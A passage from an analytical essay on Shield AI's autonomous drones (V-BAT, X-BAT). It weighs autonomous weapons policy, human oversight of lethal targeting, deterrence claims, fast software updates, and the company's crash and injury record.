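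This is a strong reply, but the comparison with missiles is weaker than it looks. The U.S. Department of Defense directive treats a homing missile as semi-autonomous if its operators' tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets are in view when its seeker switches on. The missile usually searches a small area for a short time. The X-BAT is supposed to have a range of 2,000 nautical miles, so it could search a much larger area for much longer, and the commander would know much less about what it might find. The Harpy is a closer match, although it homes in on radar signals, which a bus doesn't give off.

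The problem gets worse with time, because a description that was true when permission was given may be false by the time of the attack hours later. NOTUS reports that US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the war with Iran, reportedly because old data labelled it as a military facility (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The case shows the danger of acting on outdated information, and also that human approval doesn't prevent every mistake.

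More reviewers would only partly help, because of automation bias, the over-trust in machines that Mako warns about. Someone who has approved 300 sound proposals in the past hour will probably approve the next one without much thought.

Responsibility is also harder to assign when something goes wrong. Carlson would answer that the operator has the same duties as with any other weapon. That works fairly well for a Hellfire, because one that misses usually lands near where the pilot aimed. It works less well if a drone destroys a bus eight miles along the road. The commander permitted attacks only on launchers, and the manufacturer can say that the error was within the tested rate. In his example of the scattered tank formation, Tan finds it unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible for later unlawful strikes.

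Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants, partly because they can't read subtle signs of what people intend. This objection is much stronger for attacks on people than for attacks on equipment. A missile launcher is a military object whatever its crew intends, while a man with a rifle could be a soldier, a farmer or someone trying to surrender. Scientific American's *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence* reports that the heads of the United Nations and the Red Cross have jointly asked states for specific prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons.

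### Whether "no one wants that"

In the 2026 interview, Tseng said that leaving the decision to humans was the policy of Shield AI, the Pentagon and NATO. Pentagon policy does not require a person to approve each attack, so he was wrong about the Pentagon if that is what he meant. A Pentagon official made that mistake in June 2026, telling NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". According to the Congressional Research Service, officials have said that competitors might compel the United States to develop lethal autonomous weapons. Tseng may still be right about current practice, since Tan knows of no reports that the United States has deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons.

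The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. That wording is about as loose as the Pentagon's.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a more serious problem for the claim that "no one wants that". In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI labs to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", including weapons development, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its ban on fully autonomous weapons, and on February 27 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon soon signed a deal with OpenAI that permits any lawful use. US policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so lawful use can include them. Seventeen months earlier, Tseng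 had dismissed a change in the American position as a crazy hypothetical.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Pirate Wires (2026) that he had asked Anthropic to imagine hundreds of drones attacking a base while people there slept, and a hypersonic missile barrage that left 90 seconds to respond. He said Anthropic was willing to consider exceptions but wanted the Pentagon to call each time it needed one. Anthropic called that account "patently false".

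Both of Michael's examples are defensive, and people are plainly too slow to handle them. They do little to justify a drone that hunts launchers along a road, where commanders often have more time. But Michael doesn't deny that the Pentagon wants autonomous weapons, and the military is working on procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, as SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports. Anthropic objected that its technology isn't reliable enough yet. That is a weaker position in principle than Tseng's "always", though Anthropic lost its relationship with the Pentagon by holding to it.

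Tseng's claim about Congress is better supported, since members of both parties want humans to keep control. Vice President Vance has also said that humans must make life-and-death decisions, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. But Congress hasn't banned autonomous weapons, and so far it has mostly required information about them. The Congressional Research Service lists laws that require a yearly report through 2029 on the weapons' approval and deployment, and notice of any waiver of the Pentagon's senior review.

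On July 16, 2026, three House Democrats and one Republican introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, as Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* reports. Missile defence would be exempt. For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source.

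The word "or" means oversight alone would be enough, so an X-BAT with a supervisor able to stop it could probably comply. The verification rule might be stricter. If it applies to every vehicle the software picks out, an X-BAT with no radio link couldn't attack a launcher it had found itself, because nobody could check the target against another source.

The bill went to the House Armed Services Committee and doesn't seem to have moved since. According to Axios, any limits on military AI would most likely come through the annual defence bill. The Senate committee had already voted 18 to 9 to send its version of that bill to the full Senate, with an amendment from Senator Mark Kelly that would put Directive 3000.09 into law, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The House bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless members pass it or write its terms into another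 law.

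## Why the founders want autonomous systems fielded quickly

Brandon Tseng told Masters of Scale that he started Shield AI so that AI would power, command and manoeuvre every military asset by 2035. He now says it may take until 2040 or 2045. His brother Ryan described the end state to CSIS as "mass deployment of hyper intelligent AI on every vehicle or weapon". They argue that huge fleets of drones would deter invasions, that software has to change as fast as the enemy's jamming, and that the Pentagon buys too slowly. The war in Ukraine is good evidence that software has to change quickly. The deterrence claim is mostly assertion, and none of these arguments justifies rushing changes to how a weapon picks its targets.

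Shield AI would also make a lot of money if autonomous systems were fielded as quickly as the founders want. According to Mathews, Gary Steele wants revenue to more than triple between 2025 and 2028, to $1 billion, and the company hopes that Hivemind will bring in half of that.

### Would millions of drones prevent wars?

Brandon Tseng argues that the weapons the United States now relies on are vulnerable. It stations aircraft carriers off hostile coasts to deter adversaries, but adversaries have built longer-range anti-ship missiles. Tseng said that enemies had also shot down 40 of its large Predator and Reaper drones since October 2023, which cost about $40 million each, with far cheaper weapons. He thinks millions of cheap drones would be a better deterrent, and expects every modern military to announce a million-drone force within five years.

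Tseng's main example is Ukraine. If it had put hundreds of thousands of drones on its border a week before the 2022 invasion, he said, "I promise you that Putin would not have invaded." He gave no evidence. Putin expected a quick victory and badly underestimated the Ukrainian forces he could see, so he might also have dismissed a weapon that nobody had yet used in such numbers. Ukraine couldn't easily have fielded that many drones. It would have needed a great many trained pilots, or AI pilots, which by Tseng's own account then took 150 engineers 18 months to develop for a single type of drone.

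The war since then is better evidence, but it is mixed. By mid-2025 Ukraine was aiming to make well over 1.5 million drones a year. Ryan Tseng told CSIS that the front lines still didn't really move, and asked how anyone could send so many drones "and not get effect". His interviewer, Gregory Allen, replied that Russia had more than a million dead and wounded and that Ukraine had not fallen. Allen's point supports the idea that drones make an invader suffer heavy losses, though Russia has kept fighting despite them.

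Brandon Tseng could fairly answer that it is easier to discourage a leader from starting a war than to make him abandon one. Drones may well deter some invasions, but that is a much weaker claim than a promise about what Putin would have done. Ryan Tseng attributes the stalemate to armies not knowing where to send their drones, which supports better scouting more than it supports more drones.

If every modern military gets a million drones, invaders will have them too. Drones that can stop tanks at a border can also attack an airfield on the other side, so a neighbour can't be sure what they are for. Tseng said that a Chinese announcement of a 100-million-drone army "would terrify the U.S." China would presumably react the same way to an American announcement and build more drones. Tseng's answer is that America must stay ahead, and he warns that China is improving faster, citing partly classified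 data that outsiders can't check. That may be a good reason for the United States to build drones, but it isn't evidence that war becomes less likely when both sides build them.

Drones could also start fights nobody ordered. Suppose two fleets patrol the same strait with their radio links jammed, and one drone mistakes a turn for an attack and fires. Other drones might fire back within seconds, before either government knew. Human pilots make such mistakes too, but a software error can repeat in a thousand aircraft at once. But losing a drone kills nobody, which makes it easier to back down. In 2019 President Trump called off strikes on Iran after it shot down an American drone, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate. It is unclear which effect would matter more. Forbidding drones to fire while out of contact would reduce the danger but also remove much of the capability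 that Shield AI sells.

### The V-BAT in Ukraine

Shield AI sent V-BATs to Ukraine early in the war, and they failed because they weren't ready for jamming. Nathan Michael, the chief technology officer, told Mathews that those aircraft didn't have Hivemind on board. Engineers then needed about eight months to add it.

In summer 2024 the Ukrainians took the new version of the V-BAT to a test range and spent two days trying to bring it down with seven jammers. They also wanted to see it work over Russian-held territory. Based on information from the Ukrainians, the engineers expected GPS to work up to about 200 feet, where Ukraine's own jammers would start to affect the aircraft. They designed it to take off with GPS and switch to other navigation at that height.

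The V-BAT lost GPS about two feet off the ground and flew 60 kilometres in the wrong direction while Ukrainians and Shield AI staff chased it with a laptop. They found it circling and brought it down in a sunflower field.

The team changed the software within 24 hours and tried again. This time the V-BAT found a Russian air-defence system, which Ryan Tseng thinks was an SA-11 worth $100 million, and the Ukrainians destroyed it with a rocket. Ukrainian documents that Mathews reviewed describe both the jamming trial and the mission as successful.

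According to Ryan Tseng, V-BATs had flown more than 170 sorties in the war by June 2025, all entirely without GPS. In December, the company reported more than 35 missions and 200 Russian targets found during 2025. The sortie and mission counts may be compatible, since a mission can take several flights. One mission in April lasted two days and helped destroy two Russian headquarters and barracks. Neither Tseng's count nor the company's comes with figures for aircraft lost or targets misidentified.

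The 24-hour V-BAT fix is strong evidence that quick fixes matter. If it had taken a year, the V-BAT would have been useless in Ukraine for that year. But the fix followed eight months of engineering, and it corrected one wrong assumption about when GPS would fail. Engineers could probably have found the problem earlier by switching off GPS before a test take-off. They also knew almost at once that something had gone wrong, but engineers don't always find out that quickly when a weapon picks the wrong target.

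### Buying solutions to problems

In *Brandon Tseng's Statement for U.S. House Armed Services Committee*, Tseng (2024) complained that the Pentagon keeps buying "faster horses". If the Army of 1908 had followed the Pentagon's usual process, he wrote, it would have asked Henry Ford for a horse that needed only 15 pounds of hay a day. That process starts with a requirement, a detailed specification of what the military wants. Officials review it at many levels, then plan and budget for it, which Tseng said can take three to 20 years.

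Tseng wanted the military to describe its problems in detail and let companies propose solutions. A new buying system, outside the existing requirements process, would judge the proposals without fixed specifications. Within three years it would handle a quarter of all spending on research, operations and purchases. Those accounts totaled more than $600 billion in 2024, including operations money for things like fuel, repairs and training.

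He also wanted separate competitions for aircraft and their software, as in an Air Force programme he praised. This would benefit Shield AI, which sells software.

His diagnosis is plausible, because an officer who has never seen a drone navigate under jamming is unlikely to write a good specification for one. But specifications also set limits. If the stated problem is only to destroy mobile missile launchers under jamming, a drone that destroys nine launchers and also hits a civilian bus has solved it, unless the military counts harm to civilians when it compares solutions. Tseng would judge the command in charge by the number and percentage of problems it solved, which would tempt it to choose easy problems and declare them solved early. Directive 3000.09 would still apply to any weapon the command bought.

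Tseng's other recommendation is better because it would produce evidence that doesn't come from the manufacturer. Every major unit would practise at least two full missions with GPS and radio jammed before deploying, and the military would report within 30 days on how well its weapons and sensors survived.

The Pentagon ordered an end to its old requirements process in August 2025, but it hasn't moved a quarter of its spending into a system like Tseng's.

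### Updates in 24 hours

Ryan Tseng told CSIS that military autonomy needs performance, assurance and speed. The software has to do the mission well, engineers have to show that the aircraft is fit to fly and protected against hackers, and all of this has to happen in time to be useful. He wants to complete the whole cycle in 24 hours, though he admits this is a long way off.

Tseng said a change to flight software can take a year on some American programmes. He thinks their "risk rheostat" is set very conservatively. Ukraine accepts more risk because it is fighting for survival. Tseng doubts that a military that has never practised fast updates could manage them in a war.

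Engineers can do a lot of testing in a day. If 1,000 computers each simulate ten one-hour missions, they complete 10,000 missions in ten hours. Engineers can also repeat old tests to check that the update hasn't broken anything, and make a few short flights, though a single full-length V-BAT flight would take 13 of the 24 hours.

Rare mistakes are much harder to rule out. To be 95% confident that the software mistakes a bus for a launcher less than once in 1,000 encounters, engineers need about 3,000 varied encounters without a mistake. They can't stage that many with real vehicles in a day. They could use simulations or stored pictures, but only if these resemble what the drone will see, and the stored pictures won't include an enemy's new camouflage.

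A navigation fix can be fielded faster than a change to target recognition because people usually notice when a drone gets lost. Someone should still check the drone's accuracy before firing rockets at coordinates it supplies.

Waiting can also kill people, so engineers who learn that a weapon confuses ambulances with launchers shouldn't need a year to correct it. One reasonable rule would be to quickly approve updates that only add reasons to hold fire, and to test much longer before letting the weapon attack new kinds of target or accept weaker evidence. An unnecessary abort can waste a mission, but it is much less likely to kill a bystander than a mistaken attack. Ryan Tseng didn't make this distinction in his CSIS talk. The Pentagon's directive comes closer, because it requires another senior review for some changes, and that review is unlikely to finish in a day.

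### How much faster is development?

Brandon Tseng says two engineers can now get an AI pilot flying on a one-way attack drone in less than two weeks, whereas four years ago it took 150 engineers 18 months. That is a drop from 2,700 engineer-months to about one. Much of the reduction must come from earlier work, because the two engineers start with tools that other people spent years building. Getting a drone to fly is also much easier than making it ready for combat.

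Work at Honeywell, the aerospace manufacturer, suggests a smaller gain. *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks* (Terrill, 2026) cites a joint statement by Honeywell and Shield AI that Honeywell's engineers achieved autonomous flight in six weeks, when the work would otherwise have taken an estimated 54. In the July 2026 demonstration, a drone with several rotors took off, followed a planned route, avoided a no-fly zone and returned.

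The engineers then spent three more months on software to detect and track a target. In October a scout drone found a target and passed the information to a second drone, which flew there and delivered a payload. Even with Shield AI's tools, target detection took about twice as long to develop as basic flight.

### Crashes and injuries

Jeans reported in *Drone crashes and severed fingers*, a June 2026 Reuters investigation, that more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in Shield AI's own fleet had crashed beyond repair in 18 months of testing and training. The figure comes from two people with knowledge of the matter. In February the company announced a pause in flights for several weeks after a run of crashes, one of which started a grass fire that burned more than 40 acres in Texas.

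Shield AI didn't comment on the losses in its own fleet. It said customers had reported only 10 "operational mishaps" since early 2025 and that the V-BAT had flown 18,000 hours since 2019. Even if all those hours fell within the 18 months, 50 losses would mean one for every 360 flight hours.

Propellers have also seriously injured two people. After a US servicemember lost three fingertips in the 2024 accident, Navy investigators found that Shield AI's pre-flight briefing did not include enough emergency instructions. Training on what to do when a drone tips over had included no practical exercises. V-BATs stopped flying for two weeks. Ryan Tseng called the accident unfortunate and denied that the company had deeper safety problems. Shield AI added a warning near the propeller and hands-on training, and later a way for the drone to launch and land without anyone's help.

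On May 12, 2026, a V-BAT propeller severed two fingers of a Romanian Navy official and fractured a third during training off Texas. Shield AI blamed an unspecified "violation of established safety procedures" and said the product had no defect. Romania said it was too early to assign fault. Whoever was at fault, a second injury of the same kind suggests the earlier fixes weren't enough.

Jacob Miller, a former product manager, makes a more serious accusation in a whistleblower complaint. He alleges that Shield AI falsified or removed data in crash reports and told the Greek military a V-BAT was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it. He also says the company fired him for raising safety concerns. Shield AI says his claims lack merit, and no court seems to have ruled on them. Crashing test aircraft can be a good way to learn, but only if engineers and customers get honest reports.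 If Miller is right, some customers judged the risk on false information.

Later in June, Jeff Mabry, the new head of the V-BAT programme, defended its record in Shield AI's *V-BAT* (2026). He said that most mishaps cause only minor damage, that the company has passed every government audit and that V-BATs are ready to fly more than 98% of the time. He didn't give a crash rate, and a high readiness rate doesn't rule out frequent crashes.

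### The X-BAT

Shield AI is taking a much bigger risk on fast development with the X-BAT. The aircraft takes off vertically from its tail, using an engine usually found in an F-16 and a nozzle that steers the thrust. By the time it returns, it has burned most of its fuel, so it is light enough to land tail first without its afterburner. In 2025 TWZ reported a planned length of 26 feet and a wingspan of 39 feet, but the shape has changed a lot since.

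Armor Harris told TWZ that the United States loses more aircraft on the ground than in the air in wargames, partly because China can destroy runways. An X-BAT could operate without a runway, from islands and small ships. When Shield AI (2025) unveiled it, Brandon Tseng called airpower without runways "the holy grail of deterrence". This is a better argument than his claim about Putin, because an enemy has less to gain from a surprise attack if it can't destroy the aircraft before they take off.

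The X-BAT's price fits less well with the case for cheap drones. Jeans reports that each one is expected to cost about $30 million. Shield AI promised purchase and lifetime costs roughly a tenth of those of fifth-generation jets such as the F-35. But an F-35 costs roughly $80 million to $110 million, so the X-BAT's purchase price would be closer to a third. It could save more over its lifetime, because nobody has to fly it regularly to stay in practice. Its price isn't far below the $40 million that Tseng considers too much to lose in a Reaper, although the X-BAT should be harder to shoot down.

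The Navy is the main sponsor. In October 2026 it added $150 million, which brought investment by the company and the government to $400 million, according to Shield AI (2026). A pitch document that Reuters saw put the cost of developing four prototypes by 2029 at $1.3 billion.

Shield AI showed the first full-scale X-BAT prototype in Texas in early November, a year after unveiling the aircraft, and planned to move it by road to Kansas for flight tests (Greet, 2026, *Shield AI Reveals First Full-Scale Prototype X-BAT VTOL Fighter Drone*). A year is quick for an aircraft about half the size of an F-35. But the first flight is late. The plan in November was to fly before the end of the year, according to Aviation Week's *Shield AI's X-Bat Moves Toward First Flight*.

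As of December 7, the X-BAT had not flown. Engineers had started its engine in Kansas and were preparing for tethered tests, with free flight expected in February or March 2027, according to *X-BAT VTOL “Fighter” Drone Nears First Flight* (Newdick and Seck, 2026). The company still hopes to have an early operational version and to start increasing production in 2029.

The V-BAT's crashes could matter for the X-BAT, because Shield AI told the Indian government in 2025 that the X-BAT would use the same flight controls. Jeans doesn't report what caused the crashes, so it is unclear whether the X-BAT shares the problem. Asked about this, a Pentagon spokesperson cited the department's mandate to "embrace risk, break things, and deliver capabilities at speed and scale". Ryan Tseng's complaint about American caution may already be out of date. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military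 Operations* reports that in September 2026 Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this may have led to faulty operations.

Brandon Tseng told Newdick and Seck that he would be happy to fly the X-BAT two inches off the ground at first, then six, and go on from there, for safety and to avoid losing the aircraft. The same gradual approach would suit its weapons. The Navy could begin by letting the X-BAT attack only targets that a person has approved over a working radio link, and record how often the software would have chosen differently. It could then allow attacks without radio contact only if the software had almost never picked a target the person rejected. Collecting that record would take far longer than 24 hours, but Shield AI already plans to spend much of 2027 and 2028 on test flights.
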